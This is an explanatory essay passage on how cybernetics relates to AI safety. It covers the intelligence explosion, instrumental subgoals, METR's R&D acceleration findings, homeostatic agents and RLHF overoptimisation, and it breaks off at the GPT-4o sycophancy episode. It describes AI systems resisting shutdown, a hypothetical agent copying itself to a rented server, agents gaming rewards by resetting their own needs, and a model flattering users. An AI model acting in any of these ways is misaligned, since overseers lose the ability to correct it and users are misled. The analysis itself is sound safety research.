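In 1955 John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, and three colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research on thinking machines. They called the subject "artificial intelligence". *What's in a name?* (2024) quotes McCarthy as later saying that he invented the term partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought its focus on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted neither to accept Wiener as a guru nor to argue with him.

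Ashby and McCarthy had a real technical disagreement. Ashby's homeostat was a physical device, whereas McCarthy thought the key was to program general-purpose digital computers. By the summer of 1956, Samuel had his draughts program, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had one that proved theorems in logic. A theorem prover searches through permitted steps until it reaches the statement it has to prove, then stops. Unlike the homeostat, it doesn't have to keep any variable steady as its surroundings change.

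The reasons were also personal. According to *What's in a name?*, Wiener was possessive about his ideas and had clashed with Claude Shannon, one of McCarthy's co-organisers, over who had contributed what to information theory. McCarthy feared that Wiener would dominate a meeting on cybernetics. But McCarthy gave his account about thirty years later, so it is weak evidence of how much each reason mattered to him in 1955.

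The break was also less complete than he made it sound. Ashby, Bigelow and the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch all visited the Dartmouth meeting. Marvin Minsky, another organiser, denied that Wiener had influenced him but acknowledged the influence of McCulloch and Walter Pitts. Asaro counts their 1943 paper, which modelled nerve cells, among the founding papers of cybernetics. Today's large language models descend more from that model than from the theorem provers. McCarthy gave Licklider, who had learned cybernetics in Wiener's circle, much of the credit for AI's early government funding. AI researchers therefore took people, money and techniques from cybernetics, but most stopped asking how a system keeps itself steady.

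### Good's machine that designs better machines

The British statistician I. J. Good knew both groups. He had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the war, and Asaro lists him with Turing and Ashby as a member of the Ratio Club, which met monthly from 1949 to discuss how to build machines with mental abilities. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) grew out of two talks, one at a conference on "biocommunications" and one at an engineers' session on AI, according to a note reproduced in *Good 1964*.

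Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

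The runaway growth that Good described is positive feedback. Good knew people who studied feedback through the Ratio Club, but that doesn't show he got the idea from them. One of them, Ashby, had already raised a similar worry in 1948, when he wrote that a machine like the homeostat might develop beyond its designers and judge every action by its effect on itself, not on people.

Good's argument, which a description in Gizmodo calls "a simple and elegant proof", has a gap. Even if a machine can design a better machine, each improvement may be harder than the last. Suppose a machine's ability is 100, the first redesign adds 10, and each later redesign adds *f* times as much as the one before. The total ability then grows as follows.

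| Generation | *f* = 0.8 | *f* = 1 | *f* = 1.2 | *f* falls from 1.3 by 0.1 each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 118 | 120 | 122 | 123 |
| 5 | 134 | 150 | 174 | 173 |
| 10 | 145 | 200 | 360 | 217 |
| 20 | 149 | 300 | 1,967 | 219 |

When *f* is below 1, all the improvements together add up to

first improvement / (1 − *f*)

With *f* = 0.8, the total gain is 10/0.2 = 50, so the machine never passes 150. If *f* stays above 1, its growth has no limit. Lashof's estimate of how much living things amplify global warming used the same sum.

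In the last column, the designers, human or not, find the easy improvements first. For five generations, ability grows almost exactly as it does with a constant factor of 1.2, then it levels off at a little over twice its starting value. Someone who saw only those five generations could not tell whether the growth would run away or level off.

Faster generations can make steady progress explosive, but they don't raise a ceiling. If the first redesign takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole series takes two years. With *f* = 0.8 the machine only reaches 150 sooner, while with *f* = 1 its ability would pass any level within those two years. No real laboratory could keep halving the time, because experiments and chip factories take time, but even a few halvings would leave people little time to react.

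Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, illustrated the same point in 2008 with the first nuclear reactor, built by Enrico Fermi in 1942. Each fission led on average to 1.0006 others, enough to double the reaction rate every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died out. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom later expressed a machine's rate of improvement as the effort and skill put into its design, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If the machine itself supplies most of the effort, progress speeds up as long as its ability grows faster than the difficulty.

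Good thought somebody would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but his expectation that the machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry was a good guess about today's systems. He began his paper by saying that the survival of humanity depended on building such a machine soon. In 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

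### A goal with no resting point

Good wrote about how capable machines might become but left open what goals they would have. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to hasten the intelligence explosion. He soon decided that a machine with the wrong goals could be disastrous, and in 2001 he published a long design proposal called *Creating Friendly AI*.

In 2008 the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. A machine whose goal is to win at chess can't win after somebody unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival. It also has a reason to acquire more computers, because it could then search more moves, and to resist being given a new goal, because it would then win fewer games.

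Bostrom called such subgoals instrumental, because the machine pursues them only as a means to something else. He also argued that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. In his best-known example, from 2003, a superintelligent machine built to make paperclips turns the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought these arguments to a wide audience.

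The machine in this example is a *maximiser*, an agent that always prefers more of some quantity and never has enough. In the standard version it chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σ P(s|a) U(s)

where *P(s|a)* is the probability that the action leads to state *s*, and *U(s)* is the value of that state to the agent. The standard justification for this rule comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern, whose ruthless players Wiener had used as evidence that markets don't regulate themselves. So the maximiser descends from economics and game theory more than from the study of regulators.

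The control law *u* = *K*(*r* − *y*) describes a simple thermostat, where *u* is the action, *K* is a constant, *r* is the set point and *y* is the room's temperature. When the room reaches its set point, *r* − *y* is zero and so is the action. A maximiser whose utility *U* is the number of paperclips has no set point to reach, and the billionth paperclip adds as much utility as the first.

Setting a finite target does not necessarily stop the machine from maximising. Bostrom imagined telling it to make exactly a million paperclips. After making them, it might be 99.9 per cent sure of its count. Since it values nothing else, it has a reason to count again if that could raise its certainty to 99.99 per cent, and then to build better instruments for counting. It is now maximising the probability that it has succeeded.

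A maximiser keeps its existence and its goal stable by counteracting interference with either, much as a regulator counteracts a disturbance. This resembles homeostasis, but the machine would not be in harmony with anyone. Omohundro derived this behaviour from the theory of rational choice, not from physiology.

The argument is strong if a machine is a maximiser with far-reaching plans, but it does not show that developers will build such a machine. They train language models to score highly on some measure, and a model trained this way does not necessarily pursue high scores or maximise anything else. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left many descendants, yet people use contraception. Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned from definitions, so their conclusions serve better as a warning about a kind of design than as a forecast of what any particular system will do.

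### How Wiener came back

Wiener warned in 1960 that people must be sure of the purpose they put into a machine they cannot interrupt. Yudkowsky gave a very similar warning in a 2007 essay about an imaginary device that grants wishes. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and the device grants the wish by making the building explode, which throws her out.

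In 2013 a contributor to LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky had published much of his work, compared passages from Wiener's article with this essay and *Creating Friendly AI*. The contributor was "struck by the strong overlap", which suggests that readers of the forum did not think of Wiener as one of their sources. The overlap doesn't establish that Yudkowsky borrowed from Wiener, since both may simply have drawn on the same old stories. In one of the passages Wiener mentions the sorcerer's apprentice, and tales of magic that obeys too literally are much older than either man.

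Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, quoted Wiener's sentence about purpose in his talks and his 2019 book *Human Compatible* as an early statement of the central problem. He extended the criticism to control theory itself, because control engineers also specify a cost function and build a system to minimise it without asking whether it is the right one. He proposed designing machines to be uncertain about what people want, so that they would have a reason to let people correct them.

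Russell took from cybernetics Wiener's distrust of badly chosen purposes, not the ideal of balance. This is the early cyberneticists' clearest direct influence on AI safety, and it came after the main arguments were in place. Positive feedback and goal-directed search reached the field through engineering, economics and computer science as well as through cybernetics.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

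Good's question became partly measurable once AI companies began using their own models for research. In August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggested that, if trends held, AI agents might in under a decade match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. Fifteen months later, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably in large part because of AI.

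Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between August and October, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Their main public measure was an index that combines many benchmark results. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4.

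Most of the team judged from this and other evidence that Anthropic's models were improving at "well-specified" tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably helped to start it in late 2025.

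In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's employees give a much higher figure for their own work. In informal polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Such polls are weak evidence, but the two numbers need not conflict. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how much faster researchers would have to be to double overall progress:

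1. Progress comes from better algorithms as well as more training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must do so at perhaps 2 to 3 times the old rate.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power), so with no extra computing power the labour must increase by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
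3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times as much.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, stressed that the last figure is very uncertain. Still, it shows why making each researcher much faster can speed up the whole laboratory by much less.

Outsiders cannot properly check METR's conclusion. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The stated purpose was to remove information that could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the omissions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had not asked to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and, as Brinsa reports,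 admitted that the redactions made them harder to check.

Even if the doubling were certain, it would not settle whether Good's explosion has begun. METR measured a faster rate of progress, but a runaway needs the rate to keep rising. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fitted the public scores with a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI progress, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A new method of that kind can speed up progress without each generation of AI speeding up the next.

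Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is similarly alarmed and says nobody has observed a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But he adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers would need that analysis to tell a factor that stays at 1.2 from one that is already falling.

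The redactions also affect when people outside the company find out. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. A doubling is part of the threshold for AI-driven progress in the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed. On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

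Any such delay does more harm when progress is faster. If progress has doubled in speed and the public learns of an advance three months late, the company has by then made as much further progress as it used to make in six months.

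## Homeostatic goals as a design for safe AI agents

Reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its successes, grew partly out of a rejection of homeostasis. According to *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), the American researcher Harry Klopf argued in 1982 that theories about reducing deviations from a set point were too limited to explain intelligence. He instead proposed *heterostasis*, in which the agent is a maximiser. His ideas encouraged Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who later developed much of modern reinforcement learning.

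In 2025 Roland Pihlakas, an independent researcher in Estonia, proposed a return to homeostasis. He thought that agents with goals more like an animal's needs would be safer than maximisers. An animal needs food, water and warmth, but too much of any of them harms it. A *homeostatic agent* would likewise have several target ranges, and going above or below any of them would count as a failure. Pihlakas took the idea from physiology, called control theory the most obvious parallel to his proposal, and asked why cybernetics plays so small a part in research on aligning AI with human aims.

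### A reward that falls when there is too much

In the simplest version of Pihlakas's proposal, the agent's reward is

Reward = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where *wᵢ* is the weight of goal *i*. The reward can never rise above zero, which it reaches when every variable is on target.

Suppose an agent waters two large pots, and the soil in each should hold 10 litres. Both pots are dry, and the agent has only 12 litres of water. An agent that maximised the total water in the pots would have no reason to prefer one way of dividing the 12 litres to another, but a homeostatic agent that gives both pots a weight of 1 would.

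| Water in the two pots | Total water | Homeostatic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 litres | 12 | −32 |
| 10 and 2 litres | 12 | −64 |
| 12 and 0 litres | 12 | −104 |

Squaring the shortfalls makes the larger one more urgent, so the homeostatic agent shares the water equally. With unlimited water, the maximiser would keep pouring, but the homeostatic agent would stop at 10 litres in each pot because 15 litres is as bad as 5.

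Pihlakas concluded that an agent with many homeostatic goals could not neglect most of them for the sake of one. It could stop acting once it had met them all, so even a badly mistaken agent would be less likely to harm whole nations. It would also have less reason than a maximiser to resist being switched off. He thought safety goals should have limits too, because an agent that had to be certain it would never cause harm might use unlimited resources on checking.

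Some goals, such as saving money, have no natural upper limit. For these, Pihlakas recommended diminishing returns, in which each further unit counts for less. He reported using homeostatic goals for 15 years in staff-scheduling software. This is some evidence that the arithmetic balances competing goals well, but a scheduling program cannot act on the world to get a better score.

The argument about balance also depends on the designer having listed everything that matters. An agent with goals for two pots has no reason to spare the neighbour's well. The squared penalty also has a best value but no worst one. If a burst pipe leaves a pot 90 litres over its target, removing one litre reduces the penalty by 90² − 89² = 179 units. The agent therefore has a much stronger reason to take drastic action when a pot is far from its target than when it is close. A designer could cap the penalty, but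 the agent would then gain nothing from improving a situation that stayed beyond the cap.

Whether the agent would let people switch it off depends on what it expects to happen afterwards. Suppose each pot loses 2 litres a day, and the owner wants to switch the agent off for five days. Each pot would fall short by 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 10 litres, for a total penalty of 220. The agent has a reason to resist if its goal covers those five days, but not if its task was to fill the pots once. Pihlakas similarly pointed out that an order for 100 paperclips need not mean keeping 100 in the bin for ever. But much of the work people might give to agents, such as running a power grid, is ongoing.

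### Why the agent may not come to rest

Even an agent that is on target, as far as it can tell, may have more to gain. If *X* is the amount of water in a pot and *t* is the target, the expected penalty is

E[(X − t)²] = (E[X] − t)² + Var(X)

The first term on the right is the squared error of the average. The second is the variance, which measures how widely the possible values spread around that average. Suppose the agent's best estimate is exactly 10 litres, but its gauge is poor and the variance is 4. The first term is zero, but the expected penalty is 4. If a better gauge let the agent correct its errors until the variance was 1, the expected penalty would fall to 1, and perfect accuracy would reduce it to zero. Unless effort is also penalised, the agent has a reason to keep improving its gauge, much like Bostrom's machine that recounts its million paperclips.

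Pihlakas describes goals as ranges, although his formula gives each a single target. A range gives the agent much less incentive to keep reducing its errors. Suppose there is no penalty between 5 and 15 litres, and outside that range the penalty is the square of the distance to the nearer limit. If the agent's errors follow a bell curve, cutting their variance from 4 to 1 reduces the expected penalty by about 0.01 units, compared with 3 for a single target. A small penalty for effort would be enough to stop the agent from pursuing that reduction, but without one it would still have a reason to continue.

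A homeostatic agent is in fact still maximising something. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) proves this for an agent whose reward is the rate at which its *drive*, its distance from its set points, falls. Its total reward is

V = d − cJ

where *d* is the drive it starts with, *J* is the total of its later drive, with the distant future counting for less, and *c* is a positive constant. The agent cannot change *d*, so getting the most reward is the same as keeping its drive as low as possible. The goal has a peak, but the agent may work without limit to get closer to it.

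Other designs give up maximising. A *satisficer*, a term from Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s, accepts any option that is good enough. If the test is "at least 10 litres", a satisficer has little reason to buy a better gauge once a pot passes, but it would also accept 100 litres.

In 2024 Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and colleagues described an algorithm for *aspiration-based agents*. People give such an agent a range for the expected result, such as an average of 9 to 11 litres in a pot. Before each action, the agent works out what expected result it would need in each situation that might follow to keep the overall average within the range. It then chooses among the actions that allow this, without looking for the one that scores highest. Since the range applies only to the average, an agent that is on target gains nothing by reducing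 the variance. It could toss a coin to decide between an empty pot and one with 20 litres, because the average would be 10. Heitzig and his colleagues therefore suggested extra safety criteria for choosing among the acceptable actions. In both their design and Pihlakas's, someone still has to decide how much weight to give certainty.

A commenter on Pihlakas's proposal raised a different problem, using the example of an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin but is also lazy, in that it finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant. The agent would not bother to build a fortress around the bin. But it could rent a server, copy its own program there and delete the part that makes it lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly to raise the probability of success from 99.99 to 99.9999 per cent, giving the original agent a small benefit with almost no effort.

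Pihlakas replied that homeostasis is necessary for safety but not sufficient. He also rejected the assumption of a single goal. A properly built agent would have many goals and would pass them on to its helper. The helper would then stop building walls when its other goals needed attention, and the original agent would be responsible for any damage the helper did. This answers the commenter's story well, but it again assumes that the list of goals is complete and that the agent can foresee what its helper will do. Another commenter liked the design for agents of roughly human ability that cannot make many copies of themselves, which seems a sensible restriction.

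### Language models with two needs to balance

Pihlakas also tested whether existing language models can pursue limited goals when a prompt describes them. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, put two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, through four simulated tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, with 100 steps per attempt. At every step it read the current values and its latest rewards, then answered with one or two numbers. levitation-opensource's *BioBlue*, the project's code page, describes the outcomes in words:

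| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest a crop that regrows | Partly failed | Partly failed |
| Keep one variable near its target | Generally succeeded | Generally succeeded |
| Keep two variables near their targets | Failed, sometimes extremely | Failed |
| Divide a harvest between two goals | Failed | Mostly succeeded with a hint, failed without it |

The models could therefore regulate one variable but not two, even though the two did not affect each other. Each variable had a target of 100, and random changes moved it up or down by a few units per step. The model could raise a variable by consuming something, but could lower it only by waiting. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both variables close to their targets for about 40 steps, then consumed more and more for the second variable, which ended 227 units too high. In another run, the second variable was already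 about 300 units too high by step 31. From then on, the model mostly increased its consumption by 5 each time, from 15 up to 325, and the variable finished 10,978 units above its target.

In the harvest-division task, the model could divide up to 10 units per step between two goals. Each additional unit given to a goal earned less than the one before, so an even split was best. In one run without a hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from a 5–5 split to 10–0 within seven steps, then gave the second goal nothing for the rest of the run. GPT-4o mini made the opposite mistake in a run where the prompt had told it that balancing would earn more.

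The failures with the crop were milder. GPT-4o mini let it grow to its maximum and then harvested too little, often in a repeating cycle of 2, 3 and 4 units. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much for the crop to regrow well, but never wiped it out.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose published their raw logs and examples of each pattern but no aggregate scores, so their paper shows that these failures can happen but not how often each occurred. They also acknowledge that some runs went well to the end.

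There is only weak evidence for Pihlakas and Kuriakose's comparison of the models to runaway optimisers. The rewards fell as a variable moved further above its target, so a system that was maximising its reward would have stopped raising it. Numbers that rise by 5 each time look more like the model continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers. A later abstract of *BioBlue* also proposes this explanation, but does not explain why the failures appeared only with more than one goal. Hiding the earlier answers from the model would be a simple test of the explanation, since the tasks could be done from the current readings alone.

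Both models date from 2024 and were small even then, and the February 2026 revision did not add newer ones. Larger models of the period showed a related weakness in 2025, when Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had several models run a simulated vending-machine business. The best usually made a profit, but every model sometimes misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and then rarely recovered. Current models can do much longer tasks, so neither study is strong evidence of how they would perform.

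### Agents that could reset their own needs

*BioBlue* described homeostatic goals to models that their developers had trained in other ways. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained much simpler agents on a homeostatic reward and gave some of them a way to cheat. In the main task, an agent had to find a key in a small grid of squares, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, it had three needs that grew with time: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. If *h₁*, *h₂* and *h₃* are the sizes of these needs, its drive was

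D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

At each step, the agent earned the amount by which *D* fell, or lost the amount by which it rose. Each need started at 0.5, so *D* started at 0.75. Over a whole attempt the rises and falls cancel out, and the total is

D(start) − D(end) ≤ 0.75

An agent therefore cannot earn more than 0.75 from its needs, however often it lets them grow and relieves them again.

Metoyer then added an action that set all three needs to zero at once. The table shows how many of 20 agents with slowly growing needs learned the task under each condition.

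| Condition | Agents that learned the task |
|---|---|
| Reward for reaching the goal only | 11 |
| Needs as well, with no reset | 20 |
| Needs with a free reset | 1 |
| Needs with a reset that costs 0.01 | 3 |
| Needs with a reset that costs 0.1 | 20 |

Needs helped the agents learn, but once agents could reset their needs, having a need was worse than having none. Across all the settings of this task that Metoyer compared, 71 of 80 agents learned it without a free reset, and only 2 of 80 learned it with one. In a second task, all 20 agents learned without the reset and none learned with it.

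These agents had failed to learn and still chose their actions almost at random. They collected a total reward of about 0.7, whereas an agent that reset its needs once or twice and still went to the goal could have collected at least 1.46. Metoyer suggests that even random resets keep the needs low, and that this steady relief obscures the rare reward for reaching the goal, but the experiments did not test this explanation. Metoyer had also predicted in writing, before the test, that a penalty of 0.1 would be too small to help.

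The experiment supports Pihlakas's argument about incentives, because limiting the reward removed the incentive to cheat on the task. But an agent in training does not always learn the behaviour its incentives favour. The experiment covered only two small grid tasks and one learning algorithm, so it is weak evidence about language models. It does suggest that the designer of a homeostatic agent should make it harder or less rewarding to change the reading than to meet the need.

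### Machines that need to survive

In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots whose needs came from their own bodies. Such a robot would be made of soft, easily damaged materials with sensors throughout, so that it could register harm to itself. Signals similar to feelings would indicate how well it was doing, and its overriding goal would be to preserve itself. This would give it something like the concern that Hans Jonas thought machines lacked. Man and Damasio expected it to cope better with unfamiliar situations, because it could judge them by their effect on its survival.

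They tested a small part of this idea in 2022 with Hartmut Neven of Google. They trained neural networks to recognise pictures of digits or clothes, and made each network's answers affect how well its own artificial neurons could learn, so a wrong answer could damage the network. When they kept changing which label belonged to which kind of picture, these vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, especially when the labels changed fast. This supports the claim about adaptability, but the experiment did not test safety.

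A need to survive is itself a safety hazard. The chess machine in Omohundro's argument protects itself only because it cannot win once unplugged, but a robot built to preserve itself would have a reason to resist being unplugged whatever else it was doing. Man and Damasio recognised that people might fear such machines, and suggested giving the robots empathy, so that another's pain would lower a robot's own well-being.

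In terms of Pihlakas's formula, empathy adds other people's needs to the robot's list of goals. The weights then determine how the robot behaves in a conflict, and a robot with empathy may still save itself first. Metoyer's result suggests that training may not teach a robot to help people if dulling its sense of their pain is easier.

Designers can give an agent homeostatic goals without taking this risk. The agent that waters the pots has targets for the soil and none for its own condition. It may still protect itself to keep watering, but designers can limit that by giving it a task that ends.

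### Two loops to keep an agent on task

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* places the regulator in the software around a language model instead of in the model's own goals. The paper addresses *goal drift*, in which the model's original instructions lose influence during a long task as its context fills with plans, results and error messages. A coding agent told to leave an interface unchanged may, hundreds of edits later, work only on passing the next test.

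The proposed remedy has two loops and draws explicitly on Ashby's ultrastability. In the inner loop, the software repeats the original instructions to the model every 20 to 50 steps. It also lists what the model has finished, what remains and which requirements its work breaks. If the same requirements stay broken for several checks in a row, the outer loop takes over. It can reformulate the goal, divide it into smaller ones or ask a person what to do.

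The paper argues for this design but reports no experiments on it, and says that current systems largely lack the outer loop. As support, it notes that agents do better when the surrounding software makes them respond to the results of their actions. This is evidence for feedback in general, but it hardly tests the two loops.

The paper also recommends a simpler safeguard, a program that checks the agent's recent actions for signs that it is stuck. Such a monitor could have caught Claude 3.5 Haiku giving the same answer about 90 times in a row. *Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) presents a related device, a "homeostatic" controller that tracks the intensity, emotional tone and repetition in an agent's conversation and gives the agent instructions for adjusting. In Sharma's own tests, agents with the controller were significantly calmer in 13 of 16 comparisons. Staying calm under provocation is useful,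 but it doesn't prevent an agent from pursuing the wrong goal.

When a magnet in Ashby's homeostat crossed its limit, the machine's outer loop changed the wiring but kept the limit. The outer loop proposed in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* can also change the limit, much as someone who keeps overspending can either spend less or raise the budget. Revising a goal is right when it is impossible or badly worded, but this power creates a safety risk, since an agent could also drop a requirement merely because it was hard to meet. The paper therefore proposes that a research agent should justify any new question with evidence and get explicit confirmation before adopting it. If a person gives that confirmation, the safeguard depends on how well they can judge the evidence in the time available.

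## Human feedback and gradual release as ways to correct AI

AI companies already depend on people's judgement to correct their models. During training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. After release, users report problems and the company fixes them. In both cases, the company assumes that somebody will notice an error and correct it before it does serious harm. This is negative feedback, but the methods mostly don't come from cybernetics. The engineers who built them drew mainly on reinforcement learning, statistics and ordinary software development. The loops can still fail for the reasons Wiener gave, because the sensor is faulty or the correction comes too late.

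### Ratings as a sensor

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already write fluent text. People look at two of its answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second network, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is

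P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two answers have equal scores, a person is equally likely to prefer either one. An answer that scores one point higher than the other has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one that scores three points higher has a 95 per cent chance. Finally, the developer trains the language model to give answers that score higher. The reward model replaces human raters at this stage because there are too many answers for people to rate.

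Training with human feedback works well enough to have become standard. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

In a thermostat's terms, the ratings are the sensor and the reward model takes the place of the set point. It is an odd set point, though, because no score is ever high enough. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and train for the highest value of

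score − λ KL

*KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities for different answers have moved from those of the starting model. The developer chooses λ, the weight of the penalty for moving. Let the distance *d* be the square root of *KL*, and suppose the score rises by 1 for each unit of *d*. Training then settles at *d* = 1/(2λ), so the model stops at a distance of 5 when λ is 0.1 and 12.5 when λ is 0.04. The penalty keeps the model near its starting behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was good.

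### When more training makes the answers worse

A reward model only estimates what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when training relies too much on that estimate. They replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and then trained language models to score highly on the smaller reward models. The gold model let them measure true quality at every stage, which would have been far too expensive with human raters.

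The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, but the true quality rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

where *R* is the improvement in true quality over the starting model, and *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, the curve gives these values:

| Distance from the starting model (*d*) | Improvement in true quality |
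|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 1.35 |
| 12 | 0.07 |
| 15 | −1.25 |

Quality peaks near 4.5 and returns to its starting level just past 12. In the example above, a λ of 0.1 would stop the model close to the peak, but a λ of 0.04 would let it lose all its gains. The developer of a real model sees the score keep rising but cannot see this quality curve.

Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from answers unlike any that the reward model learned from. If longer answers were usually better in its examples, the reward model may reward length without limit, and the language model will write far more than readers want. Random errors in the ratings cannot explain the fall, because they would slow the improvement in quality but not reverse it. If a score is the true quality plus noise, and the two vary equally, about half of any rise in the score is real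 and the rest is luck.

Their penalty did not prevent this. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though they warned that the result might depend on their settings. Better reward models helped more. Larger ones had a smaller *b*. In the example, if *b* falls from 0.4 to 0.3, the peak moves from about 4.5 to about 10.

Fresh ratings should help too. A reward model trained once and never updated is like a thermometer that nobody has checked since the room changed. If the developer divides the training into *k* equal stages and collects new ratings before each one, the formula predicts an extra gain of

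b d ln k

At a distance of 4.5, four stages would give an improvement of about 4.3 instead of 1.8. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up, and they expected it to fail if the stages became too short. Still, the result is a good argument for consulting people throughout training instead of only once at the start.

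The models in this study are now very old, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern and fitted the same curve to methods that learn from people's choices without training a separate reward model. The problem therefore does not depend on having a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of ratings can support. In their simplified model, the average gain in quality can be at most

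σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here *K* is the limit on *KL*, *M* is the number of comparisons, *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request, and σ is how widely the answers vary in quality. The smaller of the two quantities in the braces determines the ceiling. With 300,000 comparisons and a *p* of 1 per cent, the logarithm is 8.7, so raising *K* above 8.7 cannot raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only about 12 per cent.

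In their experiments, which also used a large model in place of people, a curve of this shape explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. Ashby's law similarly implies that a regulator can do no better than its information and range of responses allow, but the paper does not derive its result from that law. Aouad and colleagues do cite Wiener's 1960 article as an early statement of the danger of optimising a badly specified objective, so his warning has reached this literature more clearly than the idea of the thermostat has.

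### The update that flattered people

None of these studies measured the gap between what people choose and what is good for them, because they relied on a gold reward model, which has no interests. OpenAI encountered this gap in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. The new version praised bad ideas and, by OpenAI's account, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

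OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often means something has gone wrong, so using this feedback was sensible. But people also tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the older one that limited flattery.

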